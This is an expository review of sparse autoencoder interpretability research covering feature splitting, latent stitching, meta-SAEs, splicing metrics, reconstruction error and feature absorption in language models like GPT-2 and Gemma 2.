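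In a dictionary of limited width, the composite uses a latent that could have represented another feature. For example, an SAE might have only three latents, and the data might contain a third concept, at right angles to the first two, that occurs with strength 5. Without a latent for this concept, the squared error is 25 each time it occurs. With one, the penalty is 1. Leaving it out raises the loss by 24 per occurrence, while the composite lowers the loss by 0.4 each time the first two concepts occur together. If they occur together more than 60 times as often as the third concept occurs, the loss is lower when the SAE learns the composite and misses the third concept.

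Till reinterpreted the published examples this way. Suppose that the true features are "the", "mathematical prose", "topology" and "abstract algebra". A narrow SAE would have room for the frequent combination of "the" with mathematical prose. A wider one could add rarer combinations, such as "the" in mathematical prose about topology. Latents would become more specific as the dictionary grew, even though the model's own features stayed the same. This would also produce the clusters on the map, because combinations that share a feature point in similar directions. For example, if the directions for "the", mathematics and physics are at right angles, an equal mixture of "the" and mathematics has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with an equal mixture of "the" and physics.

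A commenter extended the conjecture about unlimited width, arguing that an SAE with enough latents could have one for every possible input. This would give perfect reconstruction with one active latent at a time but reveal nothing about the structure of the data. The commenter still thought too much splitting was better than too little, since researchers could trace a model's computations through the smaller pieces. Till mostly agreed but replied that rare features might be missing altogether, even from combinations of latents. Missing features are a more serious problem than split ones because researchers cannot reassemble them from what the SAE learned.

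Routine metrics would not have exposed the problem. When Templeton and colleagues scaled SAEs up to Claude 3 Sonnet, they used the training loss as a guide to quality because low-loss dictionaries tended to have interpretable latents, though they acknowledged that the guide was imperfect. Composite latents also lower the loss, and "the in mathematical prose" is easy to interpret. Till's argument came from considering which latents lower the loss, and it needed no new training runs or tools. Insight therefore led both to recognizing splitting as a fault and to explaining it.

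### A toy model with known features

Till also proposed a remedy: adding a penalty on the cosine similarity between decoder directions. If the true features are nearly at right angles, the penalty should reduce reconstruction quality only slightly. One reader tried this with 8,192 latents on a one-layer model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about 18 active latents instead of 17, but the reader did not report whether the new latents represented individual concepts.

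The next month, *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) presented a case where the true features were known. The data had two sets of two features, which one can picture as two colours and two shapes. Every input combined one feature from each set, and all four combinations were equally common. A small network compressed the inputs into two dimensions, with the two colours in opposite directions along one axis and the two shapes in opposite directions along the other.

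An SAE with four latents can represent this data in two ways. Its latents can lie along the axes, one for each colour and one for each shape, so that two fire on every input, or along the diagonals, one for each coloured shape, so that only one fires. When both features have strength 1, the latents' total strength is 2 in the first case and about 1.41 in the second.

The SAEs mostly learned the diagonals rather than the true features. In the main experiment, the SAE learned any true features in only one of five training runs. The team then varied the learning rate and the sparsity coefficient, each over a 100-fold range, and only one combination produced a mostly correct SAE. When 75% of the inputs contained only one feature, SAEs learned the true features more often but still not reliably.

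Till's penalty on directions that are too close together did not help here. The diagonals, like the axes, are at right angles or opposite to one another, so the penalty does not favor the axes. In one version of the test, some latents collapsed onto the same direction.

Anders and colleagues noted that their example is unusual in having as many combinations as features. With ten colours and ten shapes, there would be 20 features and 100 combinations, each much rarer, and they expected SAEs to recover the true features in such cases. Their experiment needed very little computing power, and its result depended on the choice of data. It confirmed that the L1 penalty can produce composites, but did not show how often this happens in a language model.

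### Moving latents between SAEs

Testing the idea on a real model required a way to tell new information from old information in a different form. Bart Bussmann and Patrick Leask introduced one in *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (2024). Their method moves latents from a wide SAE into a narrow one and measures the reconstruction error. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues developed it further in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), where "canonical" describes a set of units that is unique, complete and impossible to break down further.

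The main experiments used eight SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304. The simplest comparison added the 1,536 latents of the second-narrowest SAE to the narrowest SAE one at a time. If the reconstruction error fell, the latent carried information that the narrow SAE lacked. If the error rose, the SAE was probably representing the same information twice.

The result depended on how closely the added latent's decoder direction matched one already there. Of the 657 latents whose best match had a cosine similarity of 0.7 or less, which the team called novel latents, 628 reduced the error. Of the 879 with closer matches, called reconstruction latents, 598 increased it. The team chose 0.7 partly because the effect changed sign near there, so the separation is less impressive than it looks, and they had to use 0.4 for SAEs trained on Google's Gemma 2 2B.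 But adding all 657 novel latents together cut the error by almost 10%, and the choice of threshold cannot explain that reduction.

One novel latent fires on "make sure" and has no close counterpart in the narrow SAE. On inputs where it fires, the narrow SAE's error is 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider SAE's is 0.29 higher. Narrow dictionaries therefore miss some things completely, which counts against the version of the conjecture in which a smaller dictionary represents the same things in less detail.

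The reconstruction latents bear more directly on splitting. The program linked each one to its close matches in the narrow SAE and swapped whole linked groups, removing the old latents as it inserted the new ones. The swaps almost always lowered L0, which is the gain in sparsity that Till's account predicts. Leask and colleagues report in the main text that swapping improved reconstruction on average, but say in an appendix that swapping generally made reconstruction worse. These could both be true if a few swaps helped a great deal. Some latents in the wider SAE also resembled several latents in the narrow one, as a combination of them would.

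A commenter on the stitching post suggested also testing whether the latents produced by a split fire together or exclude each other. Latents that exclude each other may be separate variations on one idea, while latents that usually fire in mixtures may be corners of a continuous space that the SAE has cut up arbitrarily. The commenter proposed trying this on the days of the week. Researchers already understand how those are arranged in some models.

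### Breaking latents into parts

If latents in wide SAEs are combinations, it should be possible to take them apart. In *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs*, Bussmann, Pearce and colleagues (2024) did this by training an SAE, which they called a meta-SAE, on another SAE's decoder directions instead of a model's activations. In the version that Leask and colleagues published, the meta-SAE was trained on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. It had 2,304 latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

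A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words starting with a capital E. One for the Android operating system broke down into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. To test whether such parts made sense more generally, the team gave GPT-4o-mini explanations of one latent's parts and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

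This test was fairly easy. The four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough match of topic was often enough. The language model had also written each part's explanation after reading explanations of all the latents that contained that part, including the correct one. The parts explained only 55% of the variation in the decoder directions.

The meta-SAE's directions also closely resembled those in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents. When the team replaced each meta-SAE direction with its nearest match from an ordinary SAE of similar size and retrained the encoder, reconstruction was only slightly worse. So latents in a narrow SAE can be combined to approximate those in a wide one.

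Even the meta-SAE results do not show which set is closer to the features that the model uses. If the original conjecture is correct and a model has many true features in tight clusters, the directions in each cluster share a common component, which a small meta-SAE would find and use to reconstruct the whole cluster. Both accounts therefore predict a decomposition into shared parts. But the meta-SAE results rule out the idea that latents in wide SAEs are unrelated, indivisible units, and together with the stitching results they make it hard to defend any particular width as the correct one.

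All three drivers contributed to these tests. The comparisons needed a range of SAEs and a program that could try thousands of latents, but GPT-2 and the SAEs were fairly small. Since 2023, the missing piece had been the idea of moving latents from one dictionary to another, or of treating a dictionary as data.

### Whether splitting is a fault

Whether splitting is a fault depends partly on what someone wants from an SAE. Leask and colleagues concluded that researchers should choose a width to suit their task. On eight datasets, they tested how well the single best latent could identify properties such as the sentiment of a review, and found no consistent relation between accuracy and width. A split may therefore help or hurt a researcher who wants one useful latent, but it is a fault for someone who wants a complete list of a model's concepts, because the list changes with the width the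 researcher chooses.

Later work attributes some of the problem to sparsity rather than width. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) examines BatchTopK SAEs, which have no L1 penalty. If the number of active latents is set too low, the SAE mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and if it is too high, the SAE finds other solutions that also mix them. Composite latents can therefore arise without an L1 penalty. Till had doubted that any sparsity setting would avoid them, but *Sparse but Wrong* offers a method for finding the right one and concludes that most commonly used SAEs are too sparse. The method finds the correct value in toy models. In language models the evidence is indirect: small sets of latents work best as probes at the recommended value.

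Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) found in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in synthetic data. This gives little support to the hope that SAE latents are usually true features. The figure reflects every kind of failure, so it does not show how much splitting contributed.

When base64 is split between a letter latent and a digit latent, a researcher who finds both can still recover the broader category. Feature absorption, an asymmetric form of splitting, is riskier because the general latent remains and looks complete despite its gaps.

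## What is lost when reconstructions replace activations

Researchers can also test a dictionary as a whole by splicing. They run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one point with the SAE's reconstructions, and let the rest of the model continue from there. If the SAE has captured everything that the later parts of the model use, the predictions should stay the same, but in practice they get worse.

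In 2023, Anthropic's researchers measured how much a model's performance dropped when SAE reconstructions replaced its activations, and they reported the result as a partial success. Within months, other people were citing similar measurements as evidence against SAEs because they were comparing the results with a different baseline.

### Loss recovered

A language model's loss on a token is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 50% gives a loss of 0.69, and 5% gives 3.00. Splicing raises the average loss over a large sample of text. To turn this rise into a percentage, researchers also measure the loss after setting the same activations to zero, which they call zero ablation. Then:

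loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_spliced) / (L_ablated − L_intact)

A score of 100% means the model predicts as well with the reconstructions as with its own activations, and 0% means it predicts no better than it would with zeros in their place.

Bricken and colleagues reported that their main dictionary, A/1, recovered 79% of the loss, meaning that replacing the MLP's activations with its reconstructions raised the loss 21% as much as removing the MLP did. Their widest dictionary, A/5, had 32 times as many latents and recovered 94.5%.

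They advised readers to take these numbers with "a significant grain of salt". They expected a long tail of features, in which each further percentage point takes more latents than the one before. They also doubted that all the latents were fully interpretable. If some were not, the share of the loss recovered would be larger than the share that anyone understands. Still, they thought the 79% measured something real, because switching off individual latents made the expected tokens less likely.

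The team also described a stricter test, which would replace each latent's real activation strength with the strength a language model predicts from the latent's written explanation. This would test the explanations as well as the SAE. But they estimated that the simplest version would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

A program can compute loss recovered for any SAE without supervision, and the shortfall was clear in a small one-layer model, so tooling was enough to detect it initially.

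### A different comparison

In February 2024, Bloom released 12 SAEs, one for each layer of GPT-2 Small (*Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*). Each has about 25,000 latents and reconstructs the residual stream, the running total of everything that earlier layers have computed. GPT-2's normal loss was about 3.3. When one SAE's reconstruction replaced the activations, the loss ranged from 3.32 in the first layer to 3.57 in the last. Bloom called these scores "pretty good".

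A reader thought a rise of 0.3 was substantial. On the Pile, it is roughly the gap between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, models from the same public family with 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters. By this comparison, splicing in the worst of the SAEs does about as much damage as making the model seven times smaller. Another participant thought this was probably about right, but pointed out that Bloom had used different text and a different tokenizer, so the gaps were not strictly comparable. Bloom suggested changing the claim to "pretty good as compared to our previous results".

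The loss-recovered metric would have hidden the problem. Even the worst of the 12 SAEs recovers 96% of the loss if zeroing the residual stream gives a loss of about 10.8, the same as guessing evenly among GPT-2's roughly 50,000 tokens.

In a later forum discussion, a commenter made the same point with round numbers. Suppose the loss is 13 after ablation, 3 with the SAE and 2 for the intact model. The SAE recovers (13 − 3) / (13 − 2), or 91%, of the loss. But a loss of 2 corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token, and a loss of 3 to only 5%. The score is high because the ablated model is so bad. Against a baseline with a loss of 4, which a small but working model might have, the same SAE would score 50%.

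The percentage also depends on where the SAE is placed. Zeroing the residual stream erases everything the model has computed up to that point, while zeroing an MLP leaves the rest of the model intact. The 79% for A/1 and the 96% for GPT-2's last layer are therefore not comparable.

Arthur Conmy, who worked on gated SAEs at Google DeepMind, did not think zero ablation was a great baseline, but he said his team used it mostly for continuity with Anthropic's earlier work. It was also a bit easier to explain than replacing activations with their average, which requires choosing data to average over.

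The reader recognized the problem through insight, by comparing the raw losses Bloom had published with those of other models. This took no new run or metric, but percentages alone would not have allowed the comparison.

### Whether the lost performance matters

Later in the exchange under Bloom's post, one participant argued that a large rise in loss matters only if an SAE is supposed to replace the model's activations on every kind of text. Someone who wants to explain a model's behavior on a narrow task, steer the model or monitor it for lies may not need an SAE that can do this.

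The critic replied that good results on narrow text prove little, because almost any method can reconstruct activations perfectly if the text is narrow enough. If the text were a single token, a researcher could call the whole activation one "feature" and reproduce it exactly, but that explanation would be worthless on any other input. The critic also expected a model to use a fairly small set of general algorithms for many tasks. A dictionary that needs different latents for each task, and still reconstructs ordinary text badly, has probably missed those algorithms.

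The other participant did not find this obvious, and thought that large models might get their abilities from a huge number of crude rules of thumb. If so, a dictionary could describe some of the rules correctly and miss the rest. The measured loss is the same on either view, so it doesn't show which is right, but it is evidence against any claim to have a nearly complete description of a model.

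### Converting loss into compute

Researchers can generalize the comparison with Pythia because a model's loss falls fairly regularly as training compute increases. They can use a curve of loss against compute to find how much compute an ordinary model would need to match the spliced model's loss. Gao and colleagues got their figure of 10% for GPT-4 this way.

This measure can differ widely from loss recovered. For example, if loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05 and the intact model has a loss of 2, a model trained with a tenth of the compute has a loss of 2 × 10^0.05, or 2.24. If ablation gives a loss of 13, an SAE that raises the loss to 2.24 scores 98% on loss recovered. The SAE in the earlier example, which scored 91%, would give the model the same loss as one trained with about 1/3,300 of the compute.

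The same curve shows why a given rise in loss is more serious when the loss is lower. As models improve, each further reduction takes more compute, so an increase from 1.5 to 2.0 undoes much more training than one from 4.5 to 5.0. One critic estimated that most SAEs leave a model with between 1% and 10% of its effective compute, or less. This was a guess, since many papers did not publish the figures needed for the conversion. The estimate also covers only one SAE at one layer, and tracing a computation through a model may require several at once.

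Conmy considered the measure resource-intensive because it requires facts about smaller models as well as the SAE. He also warned that it is poorly suited to comparing SAEs in different parts of a model. Splicing affects the loss least in an attention layer, more in an MLP and most in the residual stream. An SAE for an attention layer can therefore look efficient simply because the model depends less on that layer.

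Producing the GPT-4 figure took the insight to use compute as the unit, and only an organisation with access to GPT-4 and a suitable scaling curve could do the conversion.

### A replication that failed

Another researcher evaluated two of the 12 SAEs Bloom had released, using separate code, and got a much higher loss. Bloom and the other researcher agreed on how many latents were active but not on how well the model predicted, and the other researcher thought a bug was equally likely in either program. The two checked padding tokens, datasets and exactly where each program inserted the SAE.

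Logan Riggs worked out the cause. Bloom had evaluated the SAEs on passages of 128 tokens, the same length as in training, while the other program used passages of any length. When the second researcher also limited passages to 128 tokens, the results agreed. The SAEs worked on short passages but failed on longer ones. The second researcher's own SAEs, for a small Pythia model, did not have this problem, possibly because GPT-2 learns a separate vector for each position in a passage, while Pythia represents position differently.

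Later that month, Anders and Bloom (2024) tested the same SAEs more systematically in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. They used random web text and Lambada, a benchmark in which the model has to predict one specific next token. Up to the training length, the SAEs generally performed well, though those in later layers did worse. On longer passages they performed poorly and those in early layers did worst, a reversal that an average over short passages would not have shown.

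Anders argued that researchers should test spliced models on established benchmarks, because the average loss does not show which tasks suffer. He also described zero ablation as a generous baseline and noted that recovering only 80% of the loss leaves a model performing like a much smaller one.

The problem with long passages was found by accident. Two researchers got different results because their evaluation programs had different default passage lengths. The disagreement looked like an ordinary bug until someone compared those lengths. If both researchers had used the same library, they would probably have agreed and missed the problem.

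### Errors compared with random noise

Even a small reconstruction error might affect the model's predictions more than its size suggests, depending on its direction. Wes Gurnee tested this in March 2024 with Bloom's SAEs. Gurnee replaced each activation x with either its reconstruction x̂ or a random point at the same distance from x, and compared the effects on the model's predictions.

He measured the effect mainly with the KL divergence, which compares two complete sets of next-token probabilities:

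KL(P‖Q) = Σ p ln(p/q)

Here p is the intact model's probability for a token, q is the altered model's, and the sum runs over all tokens. The KL divergence is zero only if p and q are the same for every token. It can show changes that don't affect the loss. Suppose the intact model gives 50% to the correct token and 40% and 10% to two others. If splicing swaps the 40% and the 10%, the loss on this token stays the same, but the KL divergence is 0.3 ln 4, or about 0.42.

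Over 2 million tokens, splicing in the reconstruction changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random replacement did, depending on the layer. The loss showed a similar gap. Gurnee then tried several ways to explain it:

- He altered a single token instead of the whole passage, in case the SAE's errors were correlated and built up from token to token. The SAE still did more than twice as much damage at the altered token.
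- He checked whether a few extreme cases had raised the average, but the whole distribution had shifted.
- He tried 500 random replacements for the same token. Many reconstructions were no worse than the random points, while many others were far worse.
- He looked at the tokens with the largest gaps and found no obvious pattern, though tokens that caused trouble in one layer tended to do so in others.

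Gurnee also reported that shrinkage did not explain the gap. For SAEs trained on attention layers, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. He called the errors pathological but did not know the cause, and he suggested that making them smaller might not make reconstructions more faithful.

The experiment used a small public model and publicly available SAEs. It depended on the choice of control, and the next challenge to the finding was about that choice.

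### A more realistic baseline

Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction from the original activation, but real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose that later layers respond mainly to 50 of the 768 dimensions in GPT-2 Small's residual stream. On average, only 6.5% (50/768) of a random change's squared length would lie in those dimensions. An SAE's error is the part of a real activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct, and much more of it might lie there. The error would then do more damage than random noise even if nothing unusual were wrong with the SAE. Gurnee had raised this possibility.

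Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, built a more realistic control. They used the difference between two activations from unrelated text, x₁ − x₂, as the direction of the change. If activations are sums of features plus a constant, subtraction cancels the constant and leaves a mixture of features. In a second version, they generated x₁ and x₂ artificially with the same mean and covariance as real activations.

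Heimersheim had used a similar control in earlier work with Jake Mendel. It moved the original activation towards another activation, x₁, so the direction was x₁ minus the original. Moving in this direction partly erases what the model was representing. Lee and Heimersheim showed that such directions had a larger effect than differences between two unrelated activations, which made the old control unfair.

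Lee and Heimersheim then repeated Gurnee's test and got his result with his original baseline. With either of the new baselines, the random change usually did about as much damage as the SAE. In the layer they studied most closely, the damage was nearly equal for SAEs with various L0 values. Other layers varied considerably, and they said that questions remained about why. Later work sometimes describes the effect as having disappeared, which is a slight overstatement.

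Gurnee's measurements held up, but his interpretation mostly did not. An SAE's errors hurt the model's predictions more than featureless noise does, though usually no more than an equally large mixture of real activations. The choice of baseline doesn't change GPT-2's loss with Bloom's SAEs spliced in, and errors that resemble mixtures of features may well be removing information that the model uses.

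This falsification came from insight about the control, much like Gurnee's own finding. Repeating his comparison on hundreds of SAEs would not have exposed the problem, because every run would have used the same baseline.

### Training on the predictions themselves

Another response was to change the training objective. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced end-to-end SAEs, which minimise the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions when reconstructions replace activations. Such an SAE can reconstruct activations badly and still leave the predictions almost unchanged. One variant also penalises differences from the original activations in later layers, because otherwise those layers may produce the same predictions through different computations.

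If end-to-end SAEs found the features that matter most to the model, moving an activation along one of their latents' directions should have an especially strong effect. Lee and Heimersheim tested this and were surprised to find that it did not. At similar L0, latents from the basic end-to-end SAE had the weakest effect of the three types, even though end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance when their reconstructions are spliced in with the same number of active latents. Because of this difference in performance, Lee and Heimersheim cautioned that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for comparison.

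If researchers nudge a real GPT-2 activation slightly, the model's output barely changes, and it starts to change quickly only after a larger nudge. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that activations assembled from SAE latents lacked this flat region, even when they were built to imitate the statistics and geometry of real combinations. A list of latents therefore seems to leave out something important about how they combine.

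### What the error contains

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activations that SAEs fail to explain, which they call "dark matter". They used hundreds of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and asked how much of this error, x − x̂, a linear function could predict from x.

Some of an SAE's reconstruction error can be predicted linearly from the activation x. If the SAE has no latent for a direction d, it leaves the component (x·d)d out of every reconstruction, and multiplying x by a fixed matrix gives that component. A wider dictionary could remove this kind of error by learning the missing direction.

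About half of the error was predictable in this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across SAEs. The size of the error was easier to predict than its direction. Wider and narrower SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens.

The other half of the error, the nonlinear part, is a greater problem for plans to improve SAEs by making them larger. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, it stayed roughly constant as the dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, while the linear part shrank. In some other layers, the nonlinear part also shrank slightly. If the trend in the middle layers continues, the error of a sufficiently wide SAE will be largely nonlinear.

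Engels and colleagues then trained a new SAE on each part to check whether the two differ. The one trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variation unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points lower on auto-interpretability. These differences are modest, but they fit the idea that the nonlinear part contains fewer unlearned features.

When the team added either part of the error back to the reconstruction, the model's loss improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so neither part is harmless noise. The encoder does not seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear part. When the team kept the decoder but used a slower search to choose the latents for each input, the total unexplained variation fell by 3% to 5%, but the nonlinear part stayed almost the same.

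Unlike most of the work on splicing, this study depended on having SAEs with a range of widths, because one cannot tell from a single SAE that part of the error stays constant as width grows. It also depended on treating the error as data, which nobody had done in this way with the many SAEs already available.

Shrinkage, the weakening of latents by the L1 penalty, explains only a little of this. One remedy, which a commenter on Bloom's post credited to Ben Wright, is to freeze the encoder after training and then adjust the decoder or rescale the latents. Newer designs reduce shrinkage, though Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions from the Gemma SAEs were about 10% too short. If the predictable error were only shrinkage, its cosine similarity with x would be near 1, but it was about 0.5.

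### Splicing in 2025 and 2026

*Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees* (2026) notes that the loss score in SAE Lens, a popular software library, still uses a zero-ablation baseline. The post instead uses 2 − L_spliced / L_intact, which needs no ablated model. With a spliced loss of 3 and an intact loss of 2, this score is 50%, while loss recovered is 91% if the ablated loss is 13. The new score avoids the inflated baseline but is still linear in loss, so it does not show how much training the damage undoes. Even a perfect splicing score would not show that the latents are right. The model's own neurons would get one because they reconstruct its activations exactly, and Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can reconstruct synthetic data well while missing most of its known features.

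Researchers also still disagree about why restoring the error helps. In a discussion of how a model chooses between verbs, one participant suggested that the error might contain no useful features. Removing it could instead give later layers an activation unlike those they usually receive, so that they fail to compute what they normally do. But the researchers who had traced the computation found that inserting the error from one prompt into a second prompt made the second prompt's alternative verb more likely, suggesting that the error carries information about the prompt it came from. Nobody in the discussion had yet tested the error's linear and nonlinear parts separately to see which carries that information.

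## Feature absorption in a first-letter task

A splicing score measures the errors of a whole dictionary, so it can't show whether a particular latent fires wherever its label applies. When that latent fails to fire, another may supply the missing information and leave the reconstruction intact. Feature absorption causes failures like this. Anthropic's researchers published a likely example in October 2023 and saw nothing wrong with it. In September 2024, a small team in London recognised the pattern as a fault while studying how a language model spells.

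### Gaps in the Arabic latent

The example is probably the Arabic-script latent in A/1. Arabic characters occupy known blocks of Unicode, so Bricken and colleagues could use a program to label text as Arabic or not and compare the labels with the latent's firing. They checked whether the text is usually Arabic when the latent fires (specificity) and whether the latent usually fires when the text is Arabic (sensitivity).

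Specificity was high, but sensitivity was lower. In a random sample of text, the latent missed five instances of "al-", the Arabic prefix equivalent to "the". A second Arabic latent fired in exactly those places. Similarly, when the tokenizer split a character in two, the main latent fired only on the last token and another latent fired on the first.

The team described these latents as collaborating, and wrote that when the main latent occasionally fails to fire, another latent's activity often explains why. The main latent's activity still correlated at 0.74 with the Arabic labels over 40 million tokens, which they considered substantial. They cared more about specificity than sensitivity because they wanted to show that latents were not polysemantic, and a latent that fires only on Arabic meets that standard even if it misses much of the Arabic.

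This was probably the first observation of absorption, but the published account doesn't settle whether it was. The gap was absorption if the second latent's direction also carried the general signal for Arabic script, but if it carried only information about the prefix, the SAE was missing the general signal there. A linear probe for Arabic script could have helped distinguish the two. The team already had the labels, the latents and a way to switch latents off, so they weren't limited by scale or tooling, but they had no reason to be suspicious of a gap that another sensible latent filled.

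### The search for 26 spelling latents

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) did the work for *A is for Absorption* in London at LASR Labs, a research training programme, under Joseph Bloom, who had released the GPT-2 SAEs earlier in 2024. They set out to learn how reliable SAE latents are as classifiers and how this depends on dictionary width and sparsity, not to find a new fault. They chose the task of naming the first letter of a word because they could check every answer.

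A short program can label every token in a model's vocabulary with its first letter, so it is clear when a "starts with S" latent should fire. A language model must learn which letter each token starts with, because it receives a word like "short" as a single token rather than as separate letters. Google's Gemma 2 2B names first letters accurately even for long tokens. Its answer is a single token, which makes it easy to measure how much any one latent contributes to it.

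Each prompt gave the model a few solved examples, such as the information that "tartan" has the first letter T, and then asked about a new word. The team took the activations at the new word and studied them in three ways:

- They trained a linear probe for each letter, using 80% of the tokens for training and the rest for testing.
- They used k-sparse probing, which builds a classifier from only k latents. They first trained a probe on all the latents with an L1 penalty, kept the k latents with the largest weights, and then trained an ordinary probe on those. They tried values of k from 1 to 15.
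- They ablated one latent at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the correct letter minus its average score for the other 25. They added the SAE's reconstruction error back in, so that inserting the SAE did not itself change the answer.

The team could not find a set of 26 latents, one per letter, that together accounted for the model's spelling. For most letters, one or two latents were clearly closer to the probe's direction than the rest, but no SAE matched the probes.

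The comparison used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of a latent's firings that are correct) and recall (the share of correct tokens on which it fires):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

SAEs with a low L0 tended to have latents with high precision and low recall, and SAEs with a high L0 tended to have the reverse. On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best L0 varied by letter, and for rare letters such as Z, F1 was highest at the lowest L0.

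### The word "short"

The team then looked at individual tokens to find out why recall was low. One SAE, trained on layer 3 with about 16,000 latents, had a latent for "starts with S" whose F1 was 0.81. It fired on "snake", "soggy", "steam", "soccer" and "sax", but not on "short". The probe classified "short" correctly, and the model could spell it.

A different latent fired on "short" and its variants, such as "SHORT". Its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, compared with 0.52 for the main latent. But it fired about five times as strongly as the main latent does on other S words, so it added about as much of the "starts with S" direction (5 × 0.12 = 0.60) as the main latent would have (1 × 0.52 = 0.52).

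Ablation showed that the model was using this contribution. Switching off the "short" latent reduced the score for S by about 6, while every other latent had an effect of less than 0.5. When the team removed only the part of the latent's direction that lay along the probe and repeated the ablation, the effect disappeared. The model was therefore getting the first letter from that small component and not from anything else the latent represented about the word.

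Chanin and colleagues called this feature absorption and distinguished it from ordinary splitting, which they also found. One SAE had separate latents for words starting with a capital L and a lowercase l. Anyone who inspected those latents could see how they divided the letter, but inspecting the S latent revealed no such division.

The team also tried to change the model's answer by switching off the latent for the correct letter and switching on the one for another letter. In the best SAEs this worked well on average, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others, as one would expect if a different latent encodes the first letter of some words.

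### Counting absorbed tokens

One striking word could be a curiosity, so the team developed a metric that a program could apply to every letter and every SAE. It has five steps:

1. Choose the main latents for a letter. Start with the best single latent in a k-sparse probe, and add the next one only if it raises F1 by more than 0.03. This treats the capital and lowercase L latents as a legitimate split.
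2. Find the tokens that the linear probe classifies correctly but on which all the main latents are silent. If there are more than 200, take a random sample.
3. On each of these tokens, estimate the effect of ablating every latent and find the one whose removal hurts the correct answer most.
4. Count the token as absorbed if that latent's cosine similarity with the probe is above 0.025 and its effect is at least 1.0 larger than the next latent's.
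5. Divide the number of absorbed tokens by the number that the linear probe classifies correctly.

For example, if the probe correctly identifies 500 S tokens, the main latents miss 60 of them, and 40 of the 60 pass step 4, the absorption rate is 8%.

Chanin and colleagues chose the thresholds by inspecting examples. They reported that values from 0.01 to 0.05 would work for the F1 increase and values from 0.5 to 3.0 for the ablation gap. The similarity threshold of 0.025 is so low that about one in nine random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304-dimensional activation space would exceed it. They included it mainly to avoid running ablations on latents obviously unrelated to the letter, so the evidence for absorption comes mostly from the ablation.

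Because the metric relies on ablation, it also can't be used in later layers. By about layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, the model has copied the first letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so changing the word's activations no longer affects the answer. The team therefore measured absorption only up to layer 17. The metric also misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent still fires weakly, so its estimate is conservative.

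Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It varied widely between letters but showed no clear pattern across layers. The team also trained its own SAEs on other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and found absorption there too, including in TopK SAEs.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

The training loss can be lower when a latent fails to fire on some of the words it should detect. For example, let e and n be the directions of the feature "starts with E" and the more specific feature "elephant", at right angles and each of length 1. If we ignore everything else about the words, "echo" has the activation e and "elephant" has e + n.

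An SAE that represents these features faithfully has one latent for each. On "elephant", both latents fire at strength 1, so the L1 penalty is 2λ, or 0.40 if λ is 0.2.

The SAE can lower its loss by changing two sets of weights. In the encoder, it gives the E latent a negative weight on the elephant direction, so the latent's strength becomes ReLU(1 − 0) = 1 on "echo" and ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 on "elephant". In the decoder, it turns the elephant latent's direction into an equal mixture of e and n. This latent now fires at √2, about 1.41, on "elephant" and reconstructs e + n exactly on its own. The penalty on "elephant" falls to 0.28, so the loss drops by 0.12 each time the word occurs. The loss on other words, including "echo", does not change.

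The composite latents described earlier also reduce the penalty by merging directions, but each composite takes up an extra place in the dictionary. Absorption needs no extra place because "elephant" always starts with E, so the SAE doesn't need a latent that represents elephants without the letter. This helps explain why absorption gets worse in a wider dictionary, which has room for more latents that are specific to one word and can each absorb its first letter.

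The first version of *A is for Absorption* offered only a brief verbal form of this argument. A later version contains a proof. It uses a number δ that runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (full absorption) and shows that reconstruction stays perfect throughout while the average sparsity penalty, apart from the factor λ, is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

Here p₁₁ is the share of inputs with both features, and p₁₀ is the share with only the general one. The penalty falls steadily as δ rises. The proof exaggerates the drop because it lets the decoder direction grow longer than 1, so the total strength on "elephant" falls from 2 to 1. With the length fixed at 1, the total is 1 − δ + √(1 + δ²), which still falls all the way from δ = 0 to δ = 1, but only from 2 to 1.41.

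At first, the team was less sure how a latent could avoid firing on exactly the right words. When a reader asked about this for the S latent, Bloom said he did not know, then suggested that the separate weights of the encoder and decoder might make it possible. The encoder could detect "starts with S, except for these words" while the decoder still wrote "starts with S".

### Confirmation in a toy model

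The same researchers tested these ideas the next month in *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs*. They made artificial activations from four orthogonal features and trained an SAE with four latents. One feature was active on 25% of inputs and the others on 5% each. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly.

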